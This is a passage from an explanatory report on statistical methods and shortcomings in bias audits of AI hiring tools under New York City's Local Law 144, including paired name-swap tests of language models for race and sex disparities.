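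A test at the 5% level wrongly flags a fair tool about one time in twenty. A full New York audit compares up to 20 categories with the highest-rate category in their part of the table: one sex, six racial and ethnic groups, and 13 combinations. If these were 20 independent tests of a fair tool, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The tests overlap, so the true figure is different, but one significant result among twenty is still weak evidence that a tool is unfair. A vendor that runs one test on each of 500 fair models, each for a different job, should expect about 25 false alarms.

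The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is a common way to account for running many tests. For each test, the auditor calculates a p-value, the chance that a fair tool would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that depends on its rank. With ten tests at the 5% level, the threshold is 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.010 for the next, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The auditor finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and flags that result and every one with a smaller p-value.

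Suppose an insurer tests ten jobs and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, with the other five above 0.2. Five jobs would count as significant without the correction, but only three do with it, because 0.03 is above its standard of 0.020 and 0.04 is above its standard of 0.025. On average, no more than about 5% of the results flagged this way should be false alarms.

Bommasani and colleagues flagged a position only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant (z of at least 1.96). The significance requirement cut the share of positions flagged for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and for Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. Most of the low ratios for Hispanic applicants could therefore have been due to chance, but many of those for Black applicants were unlikely to be.

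A researcher who wants to know how common adverse impact is across hundreds of jobs should correct for multiple comparisons. But Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because an agency may investigate one employer at a time. If someone chose that employer because its result was the worst of 500, though, the agency should check the result on new applicants.

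### What the scoring rate hides

When a tool only gives scores, New York auditors compare the groups' scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the sample median. In effect, this assumes that every employer advances the top half of its applicants.

Suppose men and women both average 60 points on the insurer's test, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The men's scores have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10 points, and the women's have one of 8. Half of each group scores above 60, so the audit reports a ratio of 1. The insurer's cut-off, however, is 75:

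| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 65 | 30.9% | 26.6% | 0.86 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 0.67 |
| 75 | 6.68% | 3.04% | 0.455 |

Women pass the insurer's actual cut-off at less than half the men's rate. An audit that used the median score as the cut-off would miss this, however large its sample. With a cut-off of 50, 89% of women would pass, compared with 84% of men, because fewer women have very low scores.

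Filippi, Zannone and colleagues describe several cases of this kind in *Local Law 144* (2023). They work at Holistic AI, a London company that is one of the most frequent auditors under the New York law. The city had first proposed comparing groups' average scores, but that would not have helped here because the averages are equal too.

They also checked a recruitment company's real data on 77,460 people. The company had trained ten models and scored applicants from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50. For each model they compared groups by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons, and ran each comparison at both the median and the actual cut-off. In four of the 20, the two methods gave different results on whether some group's ratio was below 0.8. In three of these, the group's ratio was below 0.8 only at the cut-off, and in the fourth it was below 0.8 only at the median.

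The median was therefore right in 16 of 20 comparisons, more than a reader might expect from the invented examples. But a cut-off of 50 is in the middle of the scale, where Filippi and colleagues expected little difference.

Some employers use no cut-off. Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer may rank applicants and interview them in order until it makes a hire, or treat the score as one factor among several. A vendor could also choose a cut-off that both groups pass at equal rates, even though one group ranks well below the other among those who pass. If recruiters then work from the top of the list, applicants from the lower-ranked group may still be less likely to get an interview.

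### Proposals for better measures

If the employer has a fixed cut-off, the simplest solution is to calculate the ratio there, as Filippi and colleagues recommend. When the cut-off varies or the auditor doesn't know it, they propose two measures that use the whole range. One is the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs. The other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. These are the results for two groups under one of the recruitment company's models:

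| Measure | Black applicants | Applicants of two or more ethnicities |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the median | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Ratio at the actual cut-off | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average ratio over all cut-offs | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Share of cut-offs with a ratio of at least 0.8 | 33% | 65% |

Both measures suggest a problem for Black applicants, but the results for the other group are less clear. Its average impact ratio is above 0.8, but its ratio falls below 0.8 at about a third of the cut-offs, including the one in use. Filippi and colleagues tentatively use 0.8 as the threshold for both measures and acknowledge that no choice is perfect. They also let auditors give more weight to likely cut-offs. That seems essential, because an unweighted average counts cut-offs that almost everyone passes as heavily as the ones employers use.

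Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend reporting disparities across all scores, along with the thresholds employers set. A table of ratios at several cut-offs, with intervals, would probably be more useful than a single average, because an employer could look up the ratio at its own cut-off. The intervals would matter most at high cut-offs, where few people pass.

Raghavan and Kim want audits to go beyond selection rates. Before a vendor releases a model, it often has data on how people in its training set turned out, for example whether they stayed in the job for two years. They propose that it use this data to report three things:

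- **Predictive validity** is how accurately the model predicts the outcome.
- **Differential validity** is whether it predicts less accurately for some groups than for others.
- **Subgroup calibration** is whether people with the same score have the same outcomes, whatever their group. If women who score 70 do as well in the job as men who score 75, the test underrates women.

An impact ratio shows none of this, but these measures work only if the outcomes they use are fair. If managers gave women worse reviews for the same work, a model that learned to predict the reviews could look accurate and well calibrated while repeating the managers' bias. The outcomes are also missing for anyone the employer rejected, so an auditor cannot repeat the full check once the model is in use. Selection rates have neither problem, so Raghavan and Kim would keep them in the audit alongside the new measures.

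### The argument over the four-fifths threshold

The 0.8 figure has no known official explanation. Watkins and Chen trace the rule to California in 1972. According to an account of the meeting where it originated, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The state's enforcement staff could not run significance tests, so they needed a simpler method. Federal agencies had a similar need in 1978, when the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year and had to decide which to pursue.

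Under the federal Uniform Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap need not count if the numbers are small.

Watkins and Chen object mainly to what programmers did with the rule later. Of the seven software toolkits for measuring fairness that they reviewed, six suggested an 80% threshold as of February 2022. The documentation for one, from pymetrics, wrongly described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another applied the threshold to mortgages, although the fair-lending regulations do not mention it. Watkins and Chen worry that companies will adjust their models until they reach 0.8 and then present the result as proof of compliance, without finding out why the gap arose.

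A selective employer with a small gap in hiring rates can also fail on the impact ratio while a less selective one with a much larger gap passes. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. One that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, though its gap is 17 percentage points and the first employer's is half a point. It is hard to say which is worse without knowing more about the jobs, but the second employer's gap affects a far larger share of its Black applicants.

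Galdon Clavell and González Sendino have almost the opposite complaint, that nobody enforces the threshold. They want regulators to set firm benchmarks. In their own audits, they compare results with census data to see how far a client is from hiring a representative workforce. But that comparison also depends on who applied, so it can't isolate the effect of the tool.

There is still a good case for a simple threshold. Anyone, including an applicant, can calculate an impact ratio from a published audit. A threshold for the size of a gap prevents trivial differences in huge samples from counting as violations. It also gives vendors a reason to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps, as Raghavan and Kim acknowledge. But a threshold cannot separate a fair tool from an unfair one when only 40 women have applied.

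Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant result, as Bommasani and colleagues do, reduces false alarms. But it also gives vendors an incentive to test fewer people, which Raghavan and Kim warn about, because a smaller sample is less likely to produce a significant result. A regulator could reverse this incentive by asking the vendor to show that the whole confidence interval for the ratio lies above 0.8. With selection rates of 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.9, that would take about 620 men and 620 women.

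Many employers will never have that many applicants for one job in a year. The Uniform Guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere. New York allows auditors to combine records from several employers, which narrows the interval but may hide a problem at one of them.

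## Missing, pooled and invented data in published audits

Most of the evidence about the data behind New York's audits comes from Gerchick and colleagues. They began searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors when the law took effect in July 2023, and had found 44 audit reports by early November 2024. Some reports covered several tools or jobs, so the 44 contained 116 audits. Only 31 organisations had posted the reports, and 11 auditors had conducted the audits. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public collection of audits and partly because some employers replaced old audits with new ones.

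Of the 116 audits, 53% contain at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate, because a full audit reports about 20 ratios, and some of them may rest on a handful of people. In an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, Lucas Wright and colleagues counted ratios instead of audits and found that 96% of 386 were above 0.8. If the other 4% were scattered at random, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one of them.

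None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected at least one non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if many of the low ratios were due to chance in small groups.

Readers often cannot find out what an audit measured. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. In 86% they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the city requires employers to publish it. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data (records of real applicants the tool had assessed). Another 16% used test data, which is the city's term for anything else, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

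### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several the auditor left out far more people than it counted. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) lists the usual causes: the organisation never asked, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent. Some groups may also go unrecorded more often than others. For example, applicants who expect discrimination have a reason to leave the race question blank.

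The published summary must state how many such people the auditor left out, but not how the tool treated them.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could move a ratio. They suppose that all x people of unknown group belong to a single group, such as women. The women's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all x of them, and highest if it selected them all:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

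Here "selected" and "applied" count only applicants known to be women. Dividing both ends of the range for women's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, which stays fixed, gives a range for the impact ratio.

The city's invented example of a résumé screener, now part of New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. The tool selected 555 of the 1,181 women. With x = 250, the women's rate could be as low as 555 ÷ 1,431, or 38.8%, and as high as 805 ÷ 1,431, or 56.3%. The men's rate is 48.0%, so the women's ratio lies between 0.81 and 1.17. Smaller groups have much wider ranges:

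| Group | Known applicants | Reported ratio | Range if all 250 belong to the group | Range if the 250 resemble the known applicants in make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81–1.17 | 0.89–1.08 |
| Black men | 226 | 0.81 | 0.38–1.39 | 0.73–0.90 |
| Native American women | 17 | 0.79 | 0.05–1.84 | 0.72–0.89 |

The last column uses a milder assumption that the researchers also tried. It divides the 250 people whose group is unknown in the same proportions as the rest, which puts about 115 of them among the women and 22 among the Black men.

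In the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Neither figure estimates how many ratios are actually that low, and even the 28% holds only if the tool rejected every missing member of the group in question.

The milder assumption is more plausible, since the people who skip a question about race are unlikely to all be of the same race. But Gerchick and colleagues doubt both. Earlier research on how employers collect this information led them to expect that people who don't answer differ from those who do. They put the extreme version in the main text because it was the least restrictive and the easiest to explain. When only a small share of the data is missing, the true ratio for a large group is probably close to the reported one.

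Auditors could narrow the uncertainty with little extra work, because the tool's decisions about applicants who did not disclose their group are on record. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for these applicants. Suppose the résumé screener advanced 120 of the 250. If all 250 were women, the women's ratio would still be 0.98. It could fall to 0.81, but only if all 120 who advanced were men and all 130 who were rejected were women.

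### Merging jobs and employers

The résumé-screener example also merges the records of several employers. DCWP's rule permits this, since historical data "may be from one or more employers or employment agencies". An employer may rely on a merged audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so an employer could rely on an audit after supplying 50 of its 400,000 records. According to DCWP's published answers, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

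Merging can hide a disparity that exists in every job. Suppose an auditor merges records from two jobs:

| | Black applicants | Selected | White applicants | Selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 600 | 360 (60%) | 400 | 320 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 400 | 84 (21%) | 600 | 180 (30%) | 0.70 |
| Merged | 1,000 | 444 (44.4%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 0.89 |

The impact ratio for each job is below the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the merged data is well above it. The tool selects a much larger share of applicants for job A than for job B, whatever their race, and most of the Black applicants applied for job A. That raises their overall selection rate and offsets much of the disadvantage they face within each job. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Bommasani and colleagues found real disparities in pymetrics's records that pooling had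 hidden.

Merging data from different jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose a tool selects 60% of both White and Black applicants for job A, and 20% of both for job B. If 700 White and 300 Black applicants apply for job A, and 300 White and 700 Black applicants apply for job B, the merged selection rates are 48% for White applicants and 32% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, even though the tool selected both groups at the same rate within each job.

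An auditor can keep the large sample and avoid both errors by comparing people within each job before adding up the results. If the tool had selected the Black applicants in the table above at the White rate for each job, it would have selected 600 (480 in job A and 120 in job B). It selected 444, or 0.74 of that number. This single figure still hides differences between jobs, so a reader would also want the separate results.

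Gerchick and colleagues found signs of merging in what they call silent duplicates, identical results repeated in different places without explanation. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and the retailer Burlington seemed to share some underlying calculations. DCI Consulting Group had carried out all the audits with duplicates. The researchers could not establish the cause, and the city's rule would allow employers to share results in this way. But a JetBlue applicant who looked up the company's audit could not tell how much of it concerned JetBlue. The duplicates also mean that the 116 audits provide less independent evidence than 116 separate audits would.

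The records may come from other places and earlier years too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino noticed that the racial make-up of applicants in some published audits did not look like New York's. They want the city to require data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. DCWP currently asks only that an audit explain any limit on the period or region. Gerchick and colleagues matched 13 reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors, and some of the successors seemed to contain no newer data. An audit that reuses old records can't detect later changes in the tool or in the people applying. But a strict 12-month limit would leave small employers with even fewer records to analyse.

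### Test data

The city lets auditors use test data when there is too little historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit", as when no employer has used the tool yet. DCWP has not defined that phrase and leaves the judgement to the auditor. In an example in its rule, an employer with three years of adequate records may not use test data. But DCWP says employers can use test data if they lack usable records because they never ask applicants about race or sex, which gives an employer worried about its results a reason not to ask.

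DCWP requires an explanation of where test data came from but has set no other standards for it. Some of the test data auditors used could not have revealed a problem. Gerchick and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Landed and Conductor AI in which a standard programming function generated the applicants' scores at random, so the scores had no connection to race or sex. With 1,000 invented applicants in each of two groups, the ratio would nearly always be above 0.9, regardless of how the real tool behaved. In an audit of an image-analysis system sold by HackerRank, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. An audit of the vendor Beamery's software used only test data and displayed all its results in green, meaning "clear".

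For better test data, an auditor could run a new tool on real résumés from people who had stated their race and sex, and compare the groups' selection rates before any employer used the tool. This would at least show how the tool treated those résumés, though the rates might differ for later applicants who didn't resemble the people in the test.

The accounting firm PwC (2026) may have done something similar. Its audit, completed on May 21, 2026, uses 95,715 applications that PwC received before it introduced the tool. PwC calls these "historic data", but the city reserves the term historical data for records collected while an employer was using the tool. In its summary, PwC reports the share of applications that "passed" but doesn't say what they passed. The figures describe the tool if the auditor ran it on the old applications, but if "passed" refers to the earlier hiring process, they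 describe only that process.

The pass rate was 70% for Asian applicants, who made up half of those with a known race, and 86% for White applicants. The Asian ratio was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. With more than 40,000 Asian applicants, chance cannot explain a gap that large. PwC left out people of unknown race and did not report how many there were, although the city requires that number. The race table omits 12,357 records, some because they were incomplete or needed manual review. Including about 780 more rejected Asian applicants would have lowered the ratio below 0.8.

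### Groups and characteristics left out

Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often left out the ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for Native American or Alaska Native applicants, using the exclusion for groups under 2% of the data. Missing data also affects these groups most, because a few unlabelled people can outnumber a group that small. The group's ratio can then take almost any value, as with the 17 Native American women in the city's example.

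Nearly every audit in the collection covered only race, ethnicity and sex, the characteristics the city requires. An audit can therefore report excellent ratios for a tool that rejects most applicants over 50. Age would be fairly easy to add if employers asked for a year of birth. Disability is harder, since US employers generally may not ask about it before a job offer. Disabilities also differ so much that a single selection rate would mean little. A timed game might disadvantage someone with a hand tremor but not someone who is deaf, so an auditor would learn more by examining the game itself.

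### One audit of 474,711 people

The bank Standard Chartered posts the July 2025 audit of the pymetrics games on its website. The audit is thorough by New York standards. It gives the number of unlabelled people, describes the cut-off and lists nine characteristics that it did not test, including age, disability and religion.

The pymetrics audit contains no separate results for Standard Chartered. Its tables combine data from pymetrics's clients, and neither the vendor nor BABL AI states how many of the people who played the assessment games applied to the bank or for what jobs. Employers can change the cut-off, but the audit tests only the default, the 50th percentile.

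Most players do not appear in the race table because their race was not recorded. Of the 474,711 people, 317,513 (67%) had no recorded race and 191,455 (40%) had no recorded sex. In 2020 pymetrics told the Northeastern researchers that more than 75% of players answered its survey about sex and race, so either people have become less willing to answer or many never saw the questions.

With two-thirds of the data missing, the extreme bounds are too wide to be useful. The reported ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.92, and the formula gives a range from 0.04 to 1.66. But subtracting the published table for race and sex combined from the one for sex alone shows the pass rate for the roughly 140,000 people who gave their sex but not their race. It was about 53%, slightly below the 55% for people who gave both.

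This makes a large hidden disparity less likely but does not rule it out. The reported ratio for Asian applicants is 0.91. It would fall below 0.8 only if fewer than 44% of the unlabelled Asian applicants passed, compared with 54% of the labelled ones. This calculation assumes that the unlabelled people have the same racial make-up as the labelled ones, and that the pass rate of Black applicants, the most selected group, stays at 59%. A ten-point difference is possible, but it would be much larger than the two-point difference among people who gave their sex.

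The 2% rule removed the least favourable results. The lowest ratio in the race table is 0.91, but the table has no ratio for the 2,440 people of two or more races, who made up 1.6% of those with a known race. Their pass rate was 52.7%, which gives a ratio of 0.89. The ratio for men of two or more races is 0.87 when they are compared with Black men, as in the published table. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold, but pymetrics tells employers that a ratio between 0.8 and 0.9 is "evidence of bias that should be monitored". The gap is far too large to be chance in a group of 2,440, so the group was large enough to analyse.

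Nothing in these tables suggests that the games put any of these groups at a serious disadvantage across pymetrics's clients taken together, but the tables cannot show whether the games did so at Standard Chartered.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

DCWP does not allow an auditor who lacks the race of 317,513 people to estimate it: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." Federal practice has been less strict. Employers completing the EEO-1 report may determine an employee's race by observation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). BABL AI's criteria for the pymetrics audit also require any inference of race to be justified, although the city would not accept the inferred data.

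The best-known statistical method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose, to keep the example to two groups, that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its White residents. The auditor multiplies the figures for each group:

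- Black: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
- White: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The probability that she is Black is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

The method is often wrong about individuals. Because many Black and White Americans share surnames, it relies heavily on segregated housing to tell them apart and is less accurate in mixed neighbourhoods. It is usually more accurate for people with Hispanic surnames and many Asian ones. Name changes on marriage can cause errors, and the method is poor at identifying Native Americans and people of two or more races, the groups that New York's audits already tend to leave out.

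Errors about individuals need not ruin an estimate for a whole group, but the result can depend on how the auditor uses the probabilities. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 70% probability of being Black, another 1,000 each have a 20% probability, and everyone else is White. The tool selects 360 of the first thousand and 460 of the second. An auditor could calculate the ratio in several ways:

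| Method | Black selection rate | White selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each person partly in both groups, according to the probabilities | 38.2% | 43.3% | 0.88 |
| Give each person the more likely label | 36% | 46% | 0.78 |
| Find the two rates that would produce both totals | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |

The first method is correct if the tool responds to something about the neighbourhood, such as the local school, and selects Black and White applicants from the same neighbourhood at the same rate. The last method is correct if the tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants wherever they live. Both cases produce the same totals, so the auditor cannot use them to tell whether the true ratio is 0.88 or 0.60.

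This is a good argument for the city's ban. A vendor free to choose the method could choose the one that produces the best ratio, which would be another form of d-hacking. Applicants who declined to state their race may also object to a company guessing it, and an employer that kept the guesses could misuse them.

The argument for allowing inference is that the alternatives are often worse. An audit that drops two-thirds of the applicants also assumes that they fared like the rest, but nobody has to defend that assumption. US regulators have used BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, to look for discrimination in car loans, because lenders generally may not ask those borrowers about their race. New York City's ban on inferred data is also hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. When real records are insufficient, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP)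 directs employers to other employers' data or to test data. An auditor may therefore use invented people with random scores but may not use estimates of real applicants' race.

The city could allow inferred results as a supplement. An audit would still lead with the ratios for people who stated their race. The auditor, not the vendor, would estimate ratios for everyone else by a method fixed in advance, and publish them separately with their margin of error. In the pymetrics data, the auditor could first test the method on the 157,198 people of known race to see how closely it reproduces their actual ratios. The method would need surnames and home addresses, which pymetrics may not have. Even a close match would leave some doubt about the other 317,513 people, because those who withhold their race may differ from those who state it, even when they share a surname and a street.

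## Tests that change only a name or another personal detail

An auditor who runs a paired test never has to estimate anyone's race, because the auditor chooses the name on each application. The method also works for characteristics that employers seldom record, such as age or disability. If the insurer's program reliably scores a résumé lower under the name Laura than under the name Mark, the name caused the difference. A comparison of selection rates can't establish that, but unlike a paired test, it covers real applicants.

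### From employers to software

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on human employers, published in 2004, résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, with callback rates of roughly 9.7% and 6.5%. That is an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

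Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a much larger experiment in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points when comparing applications within the same employer and type of job.

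Software is easier to test than employers are, because a tester can submit one résumé to a language model thousands of times under different names. An employer who receives the same résumé twice may become suspicious.

### How to run a paired test

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its language model, which scores applicants from 0 to 100, responds to an applicant's sex. A tester could proceed as follows:

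1. Collect 400 résumés like those the insurer receives, and remove names, pronouns and anything that would contradict a new name, such as a mention of a husband.
2. Choose many names for each sex. With only one pair, the tester could not tell whether the model responded to sex or to something particular about "Laura".
3. Submit each résumé under a woman's name and a man's name, in separate requests, with the job description and instructions that the insurer really uses.
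4. Repeat every request several times, because a model can give the same text different scores.
5. For each résumé, subtract the man's average score from the woman's, then average these differences over all the résumés.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) followed most of these steps with real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They took twenty names for each combination of race and sex from North Carolina's voter records. They also asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without that check, a tester might conclude that race doesn't affect a model's output when the model has only failed to infer race from the names.

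The standard error of the average difference is

SE = s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of résumés. If women score 0.6 points lower on average and s is 5, the standard error is 5 ÷ √400, or 0.25. The 95% interval for the women's disadvantage runs from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. Ten runs of each résumé make each difference more accurate, but n is still 400, not 4,000.

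Whether 0.6 points matters depends on the cut-off. If 2% of applicants score within each point just below 75, a penalty of that size keeps about 1.2% of women from getting an interview.

When a model answers only yes or no, the tester counts the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked each model whether to call the applicant for a phone screen. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, only the applicant with the White name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name in 443:

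- gap: (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points
- standard error: √(953 + 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.16 points

The interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. If the model's answer was yes for half of all applicants, a comparison of two separate groups of 24,024 people each would have a standard error of 0.46 points, about three times that of the paired comparison.

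A vendor that retrains its model often would have to repeat all this work each time. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of them employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, save labour by using language models to write the matched résumés, with variants that signal sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. But the language model that adds the personal detail may also make the applicant sound more or less capable. The researchers instruct it to preserve the qualifications, and a careful tester would check that it did.

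### What the result establishes

If the results differ when only one detail is changed, that detail caused the difference for the résumés, names and instructions tested. The gap between real applicants from the two groups may be larger or smaller, because their résumés differ in more than names.

Gaebler and colleagues had 801 real applications as well as the altered copies, so they could compare the two kinds of result. According to *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”*, which covers eleven models, changing the race or sex of the invented applicants moved hiring rates by only a few percentage points. Among the real applicants, nearly every model had an impact ratio that would raise concern under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off, though some of those ratios were based on few people. But the ratios for GPT-3.5 changed little when the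 researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the applications. Most of the disparity among real applicants must have come from something else in their files, and a test that changes only names can't show whether that was their qualifications.

The average difference can also be small when names affect many decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of Gao and colleagues' pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of those favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name, so the gap was 3 percentage points. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in nearly one million résumé summaries by four models. The factual sentences stayed largely the same under different names, but the sentence assessing the applicant's fit varied,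 with no consistent advantage for any group. When a model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, some of those decisions also changed.

Some of this variation has nothing to do with names, because a model may give different answers to exactly the same text. Nghiem and colleagues therefore ran every request twice to measure how much the answers varied when the name stayed the same. The wording of the answers varied slightly more when the name changed.

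A test may find no difference because the tool cannot tell applicants apart. Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms in *Fairness Is Not Enough* and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A program that gives everybody 70 points would pass any paired test. The tester should include some plainly unsuitable résumés and check that they score lower.

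### The objection of Heckman and Siegelman

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised studies in which pairs of trained testers, matched on paper, applied for jobs in person. Employers could see differences between the two testers, such as in their manner, that the researchers had not recorded. If those differences favoured one group on average, they could look like discrimination or conceal it.

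Their less obvious point was that the result can mislead even when the unrecorded qualities are equal on average. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose overall quality is above 75. The matched résumés are worth 60 points, and everything else about an applicant adds or subtracts some amount that averages zero in both groups. Among White applicants this amount has a standard deviation of 10, and among Black applicants 8. The employer applies the same standard to everyone:

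| Value of the résumé | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| 80 | 69.1% | 73.4% |

With weak résumés, the employer seems to discriminate against Black applicants, and with strong ones, against White applicants. The same effect can hide real discrimination. If the employer took one point off every Black applicant's score, it would hire 69.1% of each group when the résumés were strong.

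Written applications deal with the first problem because the employer sees only the application. But employers can still guess at what it leaves out, and they may think those unstated traits vary more in one group than in the other.

When the tester supplies a program's whole input, an unrecorded difference between the two applicants can't explain a difference in their scores. The program may have learned to associate a name with income or schooling, as an employer might, but the name still caused the difference. Heckman and Siegelman's point about the quality of the résumés does apply here. A model might penalise a name on weak résumés but not on strong ones, so a tester should use résumés of varying quality, with plenty near the cut-off.

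Testers also have less control over the inputs to a commercial product than to a bare language model. A vendor's system may draw on records of earlier applications, which an outsider submitting two invented résumés cannot see or match.

### Why studies of language models disagree

Researchers who have run paired tests on language models disagree about which groups the models favour, partly because of the names they chose. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. A program can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. The researchers put different first names on 554 résumés, ranked them for 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and counted how often each group's names appeared in the top tenth.

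White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men did better than Black men in every test. These percentages count tests, so they don't measure the size of the advantage.

In that set, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The models were apparently responding to how common a name is as well as to the race it suggests. The second set isolates race better, but the first may be closer to what applicants would experience, since a program that marks down rare names harms people who have them, whatever the reason.

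Results also depend on the type of model and its training. Gaebler and colleagues used chat models, which read each teacher's application and rated it from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and applicants with Black, Hispanic and Asian names generally scored higher than those with White names. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The published article, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the cause is post-training, when developers try to correct a model's biases.

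Gao and colleagues' results for fourteen models are consistent with that explanation. These are five of them, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names or men. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant racial gap, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini's racial and gender gaps are both small enough to be due to chance.

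However, the apparent change over time is based on a single older model. The version of GPT-3.5 that Gaebler and colleagues tested favoured women and minority applicants, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for a model of the same name. The two studies used different versions, jobs and instructions, so it is hard to say which of these explains the opposite results.

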